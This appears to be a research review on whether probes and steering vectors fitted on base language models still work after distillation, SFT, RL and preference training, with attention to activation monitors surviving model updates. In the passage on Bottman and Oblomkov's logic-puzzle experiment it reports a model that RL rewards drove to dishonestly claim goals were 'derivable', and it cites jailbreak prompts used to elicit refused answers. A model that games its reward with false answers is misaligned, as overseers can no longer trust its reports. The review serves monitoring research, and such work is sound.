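The transferred probe reads along a line at an angle θ to the one between the centres. Seen along that line, the centres are only D cos θ apart. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide from every side. The transferred probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation, and its AUC should be

AUC = Φ(d' cos θ/√2)

If the successor's own probe has an AUC of 0.90, then d' = 1.28 × √2 = 1.81, because Φ(1.28) = 0.90. A 30° rotation multiplies this separation by cos 30° = 0.866, leaving 1.57. The AUC should then be Φ(1.57/√2) = Φ(1.11) = 0.87, a drop of about 0.03. The drop grows quickly at larger angles, and a 60° rotation would lower the AUC to 0.74.

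The last column of the table applies this formula to the average AUC of each model's own probe. The transferred probe beat the prediction in all four distilled models, most clearly in Math-7B, where it scored 0.875 against a predicted 0.833. Tsatsos found that it kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. In the chat models, it scored above the prediction in some cases and below it in others. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because there were only four distilled models.

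### Why the measured loss is smaller

When activations move at right angles to the probe's weight vector w, the safety direction can rotate without changing any of the transferred probe's scores, as in the rotated successor in the first section. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation in the distilled models happens this way.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the round-cloud formula already allows for it. If the unsafe cloud moves sideways, the transferred probe loses nothing in absolute terms, but the successor's own probe can also use the sideways gap, so the transferred probe's share is still cos θ. The share can exceed cos θ only if the successor's own probe gains less from the sideways gap than the formula assumes, which happens when the clouds aren't round.

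Suppose the class averages differ by 4 along w, where the spread is 2, so d' = 2. Training then adds a gap of 2.3 in a perpendicular direction, such as one that tracks prompt length. This turns the safety direction by 30°. If the spread in the new direction is also 2, the best probe fitted to the new model combines the two gaps and reaches d' = √(2² + 1.15²) = 2.31. The transferred probe stays at 2, which is 87% of that, as the formula predicts. But if prompts vary a lot in length and the spread in that direction is 10, the best fitted probe reaches only √(2² + 0.23²) = 2.01. The transferred probe then keeps 99%, even though the safety direction has turned by the same 30°.

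Each model's own probe may also be too weak a reference. Its 3,584 to 5,120 weights were fitted on only about 400 prompts, so it probably performs worse than the best possible linear probe for that model, which makes the transferred probe look better by comparison. Tsatsos didn't measure how much two probes fitted on the same model differ.

### Directions that have nothing to do with harm

A 30° turn could mean that distillation changed how the model represents harmful requests in particular. To check, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from unrelated labels. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three came from labels for whether a prompt opens with "How", capitalizes any word other than the first, or falls in the longer half of the set.

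In the distilled models, the control directions turned about as far as the safety direction. The safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 splits in three of the four families, and slightly less in the Math-7B family. These margins were about 0.01 in cosine, or one degree. The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every family. So distillation seems to turn much of the activation space, including the safety direction, by about 30°.

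The size of the rotation was also a poor guide to the change in AUC. The largest rotations came with AUC changes close to zero, while the largest AUC change, a gain of 0.027, came from the chat Qwen-14B model, where the rotation was only 17°. This is a good reason to test a probe on the successor instead of inferring its performance from the angle.

### New prompts, and a classifier that sees only words

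Tsatsos also tested the probes on 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals, and on 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The base models' probes separated OR-Bench's toxic prompts from its benign ones less well than they had separated the prompts in XSTest. Moving the probes to the distilled models changed the AUC by between −0.015 and +0.042, and moving them to the chat models raised it by 0.011 to 0.053.

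Here, too, the result looks weaker when compared with probes trained on the chat models themselves. On the chat version of Qwen-14B, the transferred probe gained 0.053 and reached 0.755, but the model's own probe reached 0.815. The gap was about the same for the Llama chat model (0.693 against 0.752). On the chat version of Math-7B, the transferred probe did better than the model's own probe, which suggests that the own-probe scores are a noisy reference.

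Tsatsos trained classifiers on the prompt text alone to test whether the transferred probes did better than simple text features. The best classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The probes' AUCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher on average, and higher in all eight groups for every model. On the OR-Bench prompts, the text classifier's AUC fell to 0.640, and the probes' margin over it ranged from 0.03 for Llama-8B to 0.20 for Qwen-32B. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming prompts, compared with at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions.

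So these probes partly detect how harmful a request sounds. This matters for reusing them on successor models, because a model's representation of a prompt's surface features may well survive further training better than its judgement of the prompt. XSTest controls for alarming words, but not for every surface cue.

The threshold also transferred less well than the ranking. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts.

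Tsatsos ran all the models on prompts without a chat template. This kept the tokens identical across models, but people use chat models with a template. Template tokens account for some of the differences between base and chat models, so the results may somewhat overstate how well a base-model probe works on a deployed model.

### Other concepts can be more fragile

Earlier work on chat models also found that base probes often transfer, with exceptions. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked whether chat models still contain information they refuse to give, such as an estimate of a country's average IQ. They ran a neutral sentence naming a country, an occupation, a political figure or an invented person through three base models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi-6B, and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the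 number the base model gave when asked. They then applied that regression to the chat model's activations and compared its predictions with the answers the chat model gave when jailbroken with a prompt designed to get around its refusals.

For countries and many attributes of occupations, the base probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe fitted on the chat model. For political figures and invented names it often did much worse, though in many of those cases the chat model's own probe also did badly. This is a harder test than Tsatsos's, because the chat model's answers may differ from the base model's even if the activations haven't changed. Shrivastava and Holtzman report each probe's result at its best layer, which makes the correlations somewhat too high. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base probes for truthfulness work about as well on Mistral's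 7B chat model as probes fitted on that model.

The least encouraging evidence on SFT comes from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan fitted probes for four concepts on two chat models and applied them unchanged after either quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, or a small LoRA fine-tuning run. AUC fell by 0.05 or more for 1% to 3% of the probes after quantisation and for 43% after LoRA fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning, 14% of the probes fell below an AUC of 0.70.

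The share of probes that lost at least 0.05 varied widely by concept. Over all the updates, including quantisation, it was 57% for private information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for probes fitted on XSTest. Tsatsos's main result is therefore based on the most stable of Duan's four prompt sets. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that frozen XSTest probes clearly got worse after small fine-tuning runs on refusal, though not after quantisation alone.

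Small LoRA runs degraded probes more than distillation on 800,000 samples did. Some of the difference probably comes from how the two studies chose layers. Duan tested six fixed depths, including early ones, while Tsatsos picked the layer where the concept was easiest to read. Two of Duan's seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model directly on handling private information, the concept whose probe degraded most.

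In most of these failures, the updated model still contained the information. New probes fitted on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the cases that Duan checked. Duan also repaired the old probes without labelled data, by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying that map before the frozen probe. This repaired all 111 stale probes in the test by a lenient criterion, which required a probe to regain half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70. The private-information probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 originally. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt to itself.

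### RL models that had barely moved

None of the tests described so far includes a successor trained by RL alone. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos included one for each family from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of base models trained with RL and no SFT.

The base probes worked almost perfectly on the RL models. The AUC changed by at most 0.002, and the safety direction had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the base model's, a rotation of less than 3°. But the activations had hardly changed. On the same prompt, the base and RL models' activations had an average cosine of 0.9998 or higher, and the difference between them was only 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. For the distilled models in the same run, the average cosines with the base model's activations were between 0.79 and 0.96.

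Tsatsos draws no conclusion about RL from this and left the models out of the main study, because a model that has barely changed can't test whether a probe survives change. The preliminary run is also less well documented, and there is no record of which of three SimpleRL models it used for Math-7B. Tsatsos seems right to me not to generalize about RL. But someone who wants to monitor one of these particular models can expect a base-model probe to work, since the activations are nearly identical.

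### The kind of training and the amount of change

Tsatsos's comparison varies both the training method and how much the models changed. The distilled models were trained with SFT and changed a lot, while the SimpleRL models were trained with RL and barely changed. If the probes had failed on the distilled models and still worked on the RL ones, we couldn't tell whether RL tends to preserve concept directions or whether these runs changed the models too little to break the probes.

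The same confound affects most comparisons of SFT and RL. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how closely public checkpoints match a linear extension of their starting models. They applied the first-order approximation described earlier for activations to each trained model's output scores, and measured the KL divergence between the real model and this estimate. It was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with RLVR, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with SFT. The main directions of the activations also turned much less after RL than after SFT. The first-order formula for a change in a probe's score is therefore probably a good approximation for the RL models, but probably not for the SFT models. However, any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance, so the result may reflect how far each model moved from its starting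 point. When they trained a 3B model on hard problems only and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear estimate began to break down for RL as well.

*RL's Razor* (2025) compares SFT and RL models that reached similar accuracy on a new task. It scores each model on whether examples that were close together in the starting model's activations are still close together. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, which shows that RL can teach the same skill while changing the activations less. The comparison doesn't test what happens to a probe when RL changes the activations as much as SFT did.

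*PRISM* (2026) studied RL after mid-training, an extra round of training on selected text between pretraining and the later stages. In three model families, the activations before and after RL had a centered kernel alignment (CKA) similarity above 0.998 at every layer. CKA ignores any rotation of the whole activation space, so these scores can't rule out a rotation that would break a frozen probe.

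In the Olmo models, nearly all the rotation in the probe direction happened during SFT. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes at each training stage to detect whether a prompt looks like a test. From the base model to the later checkpoints, the direction rotated by about 44° in the 7B model and 34° in the 32B model. The directions after SFT, DPO and the final RL stage were all within 4° of one another (cosine of at least 0.998). The later stages may have changed the direction less because SFT came first and had already turned the text predictor into an assistant.

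### RL models that did move

RL can move a model's representations well away from those of its base model. In the GRPO model that Nabi examined, a concept direction had rotated about 63° from the base model's, but Nabi did not test whether a base-model probe still worked.

The closest thing to the missing test is in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026). The model sees pairs such as "Anna: paint" and "Boris: cook", then some filler, then a question about one of the names. From the activation at the last token, the probe has to pick the item paired with that name out of 25. One of the models they tested was Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, which its developers trained from the base model with RL on coding problems and released with intermediate checkpoints.

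The base model's probe was 86.4% accurate on the base model and 71.4% accurate after RL, a drop of 15 points. A probe refitted on the RL model reached 79.2%, so about half of the drop occurred because the pairing had become harder to read. The other half, nearly 8 points, came from reusing the base model's probe and is the clearest loss from RL alone in any of these studies.

This evidence comes from one model and one unusual concept. Picking one item out of 25 depends on many directions, and small rotations in several of them could lower accuracy more than they would for a yes-or-no question about harm. The figures are also accuracies, so they aren't comparable with Tsatsos's AUCs.

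Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, report a probe that survived RL even though the model's behaviour changed greatly. They used GRPO to train a 3B Qwen model on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. The reward function gave a fixed amount for answering "derivable", with no proof required, but rewarded "underivable" only if a program accepted the supporting work. At the start of training, the model's supporting work passed 77% of the time on the easier puzzles. If the reward for each answer is 1, claiming "derivable" earns 1 every time, while trying to show "underivable" earns 0.77 on average, so RL favours claiming "derivable" even when it is false. With rewards like these, the model ended up giving the honest answer on fewer than one in five underivable puzzles.

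On the easier puzzles, a linear probe fitted before RL could still detect whether the goal really followed from the facts, even after honesty had collapsed in this way. RL had changed the model's output much more than the information encoded in its activations. But the runs were short (up to about 160 steps), and the starting model had already had SFT on the same kind of puzzle, so this tests whether a probe survives further RL training rather than whether it transfers from a base model to its successor. The experiment also had no SFT arm for comparison.

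### A comparison that would separate the two

To separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount, researchers would have to compare SFT and RL successors that have moved equally far from the same base model. The natural measure of distance is the change in activations, for instance the length of h′ − h divided by the length of h, where h is the base model's activation and h′ is the successor's, averaged over a few hundred neutral prompts at the layer where the probe is applied. The average shift should be subtracted first, since a shift common to all prompts can't change how a probe ranks them. The number of changed weights would be a poor substitute, because a sparse update can move activations a long way.

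The researcher should save checkpoints often in both arms. At each checkpoint, the researcher applies the base model's probe, fits a new probe, and computes the base probe's separation as a share of the new probe's. Suppose this share is 95% in both arms at a distance of 0.1 from the base model, and 85% in both at 0.3. Distance would then explain the losses, and RL would be safer only because it usually moves the model less. If the share at 0.3 is instead 85% after SFT and 65% after RL, the kind of training also matters, and RL degrades the probe more than SFT does at the same distance.

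Matching on distance can create an imbalance in skill. An SFT checkpoint that has moved as little as a typical RL model may come from very early in training, before it has learned much, so it would be worth matching a second set of checkpoints on skill, as *RL's Razor* did. The SFT and RL distance ranges may also barely overlap. Longer RL runs can extend the RL range, and early SFT checkpoints can fill in the low end of the SFT range.

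Testing one concept isn't enough. Duan's results suggest including private information as well as harmful requests. A concept close to the reward, such as whether an answer is correct, would test the case where RL is most likely to change the direction. Tsatsos's control directions would show whether a concept's direction turned more than the rest of the space. Fitting two probes at each checkpoint, on separate halves of the data, would show how much of a difference is noise.

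Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, each on math and on coding, using SFT, GRPO, or SFT with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model's outputs. They matched the amount of training data, saved intermediate checkpoints, and tracked seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking.

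For each concept, they measured the distance between the two class averages after training, relative to the starting model. SFT reduced this distance for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while GRPO barely changed it. On benchmarks of safety, honesty and similar behaviour, the average change was 5.0 percentage points after SFT and 1.5 after GRPO.

The penalised runs are informative because they vary how far the model moves while keeping the method SFT. In the two models where Elcock and colleagues tried it, strengthening the penalty cut the average change in behaviour from 4.7 points to 2.3. Much of SFT's effect therefore seems to come from how far it moves the model. Even the strongest penalty didn't preserve behaviour as well as GRPO did, so the kind of training may also matter, although the SFT runs used a learning rate two to four times higher. Elcock and colleagues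 didn't apply a frozen probe or report any angles. The distance between class averages can stay the same while the direction between them turns by 90°, so we can't tell from their results whether a probe fitted on the starting model would still work.

Much of the material for a fuller test is already public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 at the 7B size, all descended from one base model. One line goes through SFT, DPO and then RL. Six other models went straight from the base to RL, with rewards for math, code, instruction following or a general mix, and two of them trained for more steps than the others. The collection may lack SFT models at short distances from the base. A researcher could make some with a brief SFT run or, with less compute, by mixing the weights of the base and SFT models in different proportions, although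 no real training run would have produced a mixed model.

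## What do RLHF and preference training do to truthfulness and refusal directions?

Turning a base model into a chat model hardly changes the direction that separates true statements from false ones, and probes and steering vectors made on the base model keep working on the chat model. The refusal direction changes much more, and a refusal vector from the base model usually steers the chat model poorly. Most of this change seems to happen during SFT rather than in the preference training or RL that follows. There is very little evidence on RLHF itself, as opposed to preference optimisation.

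### Facts and truth

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* covers the widest range of concepts. It compares the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B base models with two post-trained versions of each, one trained with SFT only and the other the developer's finished chat model.

The researchers first looked for where the models store facts. They ran a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the activation at every layer and token. Then they ran a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the true statement. If a replacement pushed the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE, that position carried part of the fact. In the Llama family, maps of these effects in the base model and its post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

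Activations moved from the base model into its successors almost always worked, but activations moved the other way often failed. So the successors still use the old representations of facts and have also developed new ones. Transfer from base to successor is the more useful direction for someone with tools made on the base model.

Each truthfulness probe was the difference between the mean last-token activations on true and false statements. It was built from five datasets, such as element symbols and Spanish translations, and tested on a sixth. On the Llama SFT model, the base model's probe scored between 0.4 points lower and 2.2 points higher in accuracy than the SFT model's own probe. On the two chat models, the gap ranged from 2.3 points lower to 4.7 points higher. The base model's probe was more accurate in 12 of the 18 comparisons, so the post-trained models' own probes are probably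 a noisy reference.

The base model's truthfulness vector also worked for steering its successors. The researchers added the vector to the activations and measured how far the model's answer moved, as a share of the furthest it could move. For example, if the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE starts at −0.8 for a false statement and rises to 0.64, the difference has moved 1.44 out of a possible 1.8, which is an effect of 0.8. In the Llama successors, the base model's vector had effects between 0.66 and 0.92, within 0.04 of the effects of each successor's own vector. The results for Mistral's chat model were similar.

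These tests cover short factual statements with one-word answers. They don't show whether the same vector would make a chat model more truthful in a long response.

The paper also examined confidence, which chat training is known to change, by looking at entropy neurons. These last-layer neurons make the model more or less certain without affecting which token it ranks first. In each of five pairs of models, at least eight of the ten strongest entropy neurons were the same before and after training, so the change in confidence must come mostly from somewhere else.

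### Refusal

The researchers computed a refusal direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both Llama successors. They then added each direction to the activations on 100 harmless instructions and counted the responses that opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Model steered | Refusals with no vector | With the model's own vector | With the base model's vector |
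|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base model's vector worked fairly well on the SFT model but badly on the chat models. In the reverse test, removing the base model's direction from the activations hardly affected Llama's chat model, which refused 95% of harmful requests instead of 98%. The small Qwen model was an exception, because its refusals depended on the base model's direction almost as much as on its own.

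Llama's SFT and chat models aren't consecutive training stages. The SFT model came from the open Tülu 3 recipe, while Meta trained the chat model separately from the same base. The difference between 85% and 8% could therefore come from any part of Meta's training, though the paper suggests that the DPO stage made the chat model less prone to refuse and so harder to steer with the base vector. The SFT model's vector made Meta's chat model refuse 98% of harmless instructions, so the two developers' vectors were nearly interchangeable in this test.

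### How much of the difference comes from the measurement?

The truthfulness and refusal experiments also differ in method. For truthfulness, every model read the same text and the researchers used activations from the last token. For refusal, the successors received their official chat templates, while the base model received a simple "User" and "Assistant" format. The researchers also chose the best token for each model, which was the fourth from the end in the Llama base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the chat model. Activations at different tokens differ even within one model, so some of the low cosine similarity between the refusal directions probably comes from this choice.

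Each vector was also added at its original length, so a base-model vector that pointed the right way but was too short to steer the chat model would look like a failed transfer.

Another problem is that the Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction, the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests, must mostly reflect the topic of the request. In a chat model, which refuses nearly all harmful requests, the same difference also includes the decision to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that separates recognising harm from carrying out a refusal. This would explain why base probes for harmful requests, which need only the recognition, transfer well to chat models while base vectors for refusal don't.

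Cosine similarities between refusal directions are also hard to interpret by themselves. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B's chat model, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Refusal directions from two training stages could therefore look quite different just because the researcher used different prompts to compute them.

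Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal. Two refusal directions can therefore be separated by a large angle and both still steer refusal. The best evidence that chat training changed refusal is how few refusals the base vector produced, not the low cosine.

### SFT, reasoning chains and ORPO from the same base models

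Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem of unrelated successors by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B themselves, with ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. The SFT data combined 16,000 ordinary instructions with 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs preference pairs, so they used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it.

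In all three model families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were always closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.80 to 0.72, so the angle between them grew from 37° to 44°.

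Nguyen and colleagues estimated the noise by recomputing each direction 64 times, each time on a random resample of their 256 prompts. The cosine similarity usually stayed above 0.9, so the gap between SFT and ORPO in Gemma is probably real. In the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models it was only 0.7 to 0.8, so moderate differences between methods there could be noise.

The difference between SFT and ORPO may partly reflect their different training prompts. The reasoning variant used the same prompts as ordinary SFT but had a separate refusal direction, which is better evidence that the form of the answers matters. The directions may differ because a model trained to reason first doesn't have to settle on a refusal at the start of its response. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was longest in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but after SFT with reasoning its length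 grew gradually through the network.

The trained models also responded differently to steering. Nguyen and colleagues added each model's own refusal vector and measured how many jailbreak prompts still succeeded and how accurately the model answered 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions. The table shows the results at strengths of 0 and 20, mostly at the layers where the refusal direction was longest.

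| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

Training on reasoning data made Gemma easier to steer but left Qwen almost unaffected by steering, so the training method alone doesn't predict the effect of steering. Gemma's ORPO model already resisted nearly all the attacks, which left little for steering to improve. Steering broke Llama regardless of training method. At a steering strength of 10, its knowledge accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

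Small differences in the table aren't reliable, because each result comes from a single run. At a strength of zero, the vector adds nothing, so the choice of layers shouldn't matter, but Qwen's ORPO model scored 49.5% in one set of runs and 57.0% in another. These experiments also don't test whether vectors transfer between models, because every vector came from the model it steered.

The study has no RL arm, so its results apply to preference optimisation and not to RLHF. The results on weight changes suggest that RLHF might move the refusal direction less than ORPO did, but this wasn't tested here.

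### After SFT, the direction mostly stays put

Open models with public checkpoints from each training stage let researchers study preference training and RL separately. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tracked the refusal direction through the pretraining, SFT, DPO, RLVR and final chat checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The base model rarely refused, and the direction computed from it had almost no effect on refusal. By the end of SFT, the model refused nearly every harmful request in the test and had a refusal direction that influenced its behavior. From then on, the direction at each stage was closely aligned with the final model's across layers.

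The refusal direction had a much larger influence on refusal in the DPO, RLVR and final models than in the SFT model, even though it pointed nearly the same way. This suggests that the later layers came to depend on the direction more strongly after SFT. Measuring only the angle would miss this change. Labunets notes that the training stages differ in their data as well as their objectives, so we can't attribute the change to DPO itself.

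*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tracked a test-awareness direction in the larger Olmo 3 models and found the same pattern, with nearly all of the rotation happening during SFT.

*GRRR* (2026) reports a similar split between SFT and RL in the weights. In models trained with SFT and then RL, SFT accounted for most of the total change, and the rotation that RL added was nearly orthogonal to SFT's or slightly opposed to it. The rotations were much more alike when RL and SFT started separately from the same base model. RL after SFT therefore appears to add a small change of a different kind, without continuing or undoing what SFT did. However, these are rotations of weight matrices, which don't translate directly into angles between concept directions.

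The Olmo models went through SFT and DPO before RL, and at least the OLMo-2 RL stage rewarded answers that a program could check. None of these studies measures a concept direction immediately before and after RLHF that uses a learned reward model.

### Can a probe read the reward itself?

Earlier research on RLHF studied the traces that the reward leaves in a model's activations. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train three models of 70 to 160 million weights to write positive text about films. They took the reward from a list of words that human raters had scored between −4 and +4, such as "great" at 3.1 and "bad" at −2.5. The reward depended on the sum of the scores of the words the model wrote.

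They then fitted probes on the trained models to predict each word's score from the activations. The probes used sparse autoencoder features from the five layers whose weights had changed most. The rankings of words by predicted and true score agreed only weakly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.02 and 0.09, and only one of the three values was statistically significant. The probes were better at distinguishing positive from negative words, with the correct sign for 76% to 92% of words.

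Marks and colleagues also used DPO to train models to be either helpful and harmless or toxic. Probes on these models classified text as matching or violating the training preferences with at least 99.8% accuracy. However, helpful and toxic texts differ so much that a probe on the original model might separate them just as well, and the paper reports no such probe. Its only PPO experiment rewarded individual words, which is much simpler than using a model of human preferences. The study therefore shows that probes can read some reward-related information after training, but not whether training added or moved that information.

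### Does training move the directions it rewards the most?

Training may affect truth and refusal directions differently because it mostly moves the directions tied to the behaviour it teaches. Base models already represent whether simple statements are true, and chat training puts little pressure on that representation to change. But base models rarely refuse requests, so chat training has to strengthen refusal.

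Labunets offers a mechanism. Suppose SFT teaches the model to begin its response to a harmful request with a particular token r. Each token k has an output vector w_k, and the model gives it probability p_k. One training step on the activation in the last layer pushes it along

push = w_r − Σ p_k w_k

The push is the desired token's output vector minus the average output vector of the tokens the model currently expects, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the only possible first tokens are "I" (as in "I can't help") with vector (1, 0) and "Sure" with vector (0, 1), and the model gives "I" a probability of 10%, the push toward "I" is (1, 0) − (0.1, 0.9) = (0.9, −0.9). Harmful requests all get about the same push and harmless requests don't, so the gap between the two class averages grows in that direction. Once the model gives "I" a probability of 99%, the push shrinks to (0.01,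 −0.01), which is 90 times smaller. If this mechanism is right, a refusal direction should form quickly during SFT and then stay nearly fixed, as it did in OLMo-2.

To test this, Labunets simulated single training steps on the finished OLMo-2 chat model. In a middle layer, the main direction in which the activations moved had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in this model. Training on answers that didn't refuse moved the activations in roughly the opposite direction. Labunets also fine-tuned the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different opening words from 1 to 16. With more opening words, the change in activations spread over more directions, as the formula predicts. Still, a cosine of 0.56 leaves most of the refusal direction unexplained, and simulated steps on a finished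 model may not match its real training history.

Evidence from other concepts is mixed. Elcock and colleagues trained chat models on math and code and compared the change in each of seven behaviours with the change in the distance between the corresponding concept's class averages. Across the trained checkpoints, the absolute correlations ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking, with refusal at 0.81. But the checkpoints included SFT models that had changed a lot and GRPO models that had barely changed, so any measure that grows with the total amount of change would correlate with the behaviour changes in this sample.

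Comparing concepts within the same models avoids this problem. Refusal and power-seeking changed noticeably in both behaviour and activations, while the distances for stereotypes and coordination stayed fairly stable. This fits the idea that a concept's representation changes along with its behaviour. However, the training rewarded none of these behaviours, and the measurements are of distances rather than angles.

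Other results count against the simple version of the explanation. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used DPO to make two chat models less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user's false claims. Sycophantic answers fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. Yet probe transfer between sycophancy and lying changed by less than 0.026 AUC. The relationship between the two concepts therefore barely changed, though this test wouldn't have detected both directions turning together.

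The paper found the same pattern when it compared Llama-3.1-70B's chat model with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta made from the same base model with updated training. Sycophancy fell about tenfold, but the share of attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying barely changed. The paper calls this a natural experiment on RLHF, though it compares two complete training recipes and so doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

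Training also rotates directions that nobody is trying to change. The test-awareness direction rotated by up to 44° during SFT, and in Tsatsos's distilled models the directions for arbitrary labels rotated about as far as the direction for harmful requests.

A probe for a concept can keep working even when the RL reward targets that concept. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic-puzzle experiment, the reward pushed the model to give false answers, but a probe fitted before RL could still detect the truth. They also cite a 2026 finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even when its score is part of the training signal, as long as training can't pass gradients through the probe.

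A narrower version of the explanation fits these results better. Training builds a direction for a behaviour the model mostly lacks, but it can change an existing behaviour without moving its direction much. How far existing directions turn depends more on how far training moves the whole model. If so, RLHF should change the refusal direction a lot when applied to a base model and very little when applied after SFT.

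The closest thing to a counterexample is the GRPO model that Nabi examined. Its direction between math problems and factual questions rotated by about 63° on average, even though the starting model could presumably already tell them apart. But there is no unrelated direction for comparison, so RL may have rotated most of the activation space, not just the direction for the concept closest to its reward.

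## Do steering vectors made on the base model still work after reasoning training?

Steering vectors made on the base model sometimes still work after reasoning training. A vector computed from a base model's activations can make a distilled reasoning model backtrack about as well as a vector computed from the reasoning model itself. Vectors trained with RL on a base model also keep part of their effect on its chat and math versions, although in one case a different prompt format removed the effect entirely. None of these studies tests a base-model vector on a model trained from that base with RL alone. The closest comparison of RL with distillation instead steers base models and measures how much of the reasoning model's extra ability appears.

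### A backtracking vector from the base model

A reasoning model backtracks when it drops its current approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, found vectors for this behaviour in models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The distilled models solved 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled what each sentence did. The backtracking vector was the average activation on backtracking sentences minus the average over all the text. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The experiment shows that distilled models respond to such directions, but it does not show whether the base models already had them, because the vectors came from the same models being steered.

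In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it. The distilled model answered 300 questions, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers ran the same text through both models and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32. They made a steering vector for each model by taking the average activation 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracting the overall average. Vectors from this window steered better than those from the point where backtracking began.

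The base and distilled models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the distilled model's activations raised the share of words such as "wait" and "hmm" in its output by a similar amount. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore has a similar direction, but only the distilled model's later layers turn it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposed a representation the base model already had.

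Several controls support this reading. Adding the average activation, or vectors for deduction or for setting up a problem, affected backtracking much less than the backtracking vector did. Random noise made the model write "Wait" more often, but the increase was far smaller than with the backtracking vector. The base model's vector doesn't work by directly raising the probability of "wait" or "but" in the output, so it probably represents something more abstract, perhaps doubt about the previous step.

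However, the direction was a poor detector of backtracking. Activations lay along it through much of the text, sometimes where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. They studied only one pair of models.

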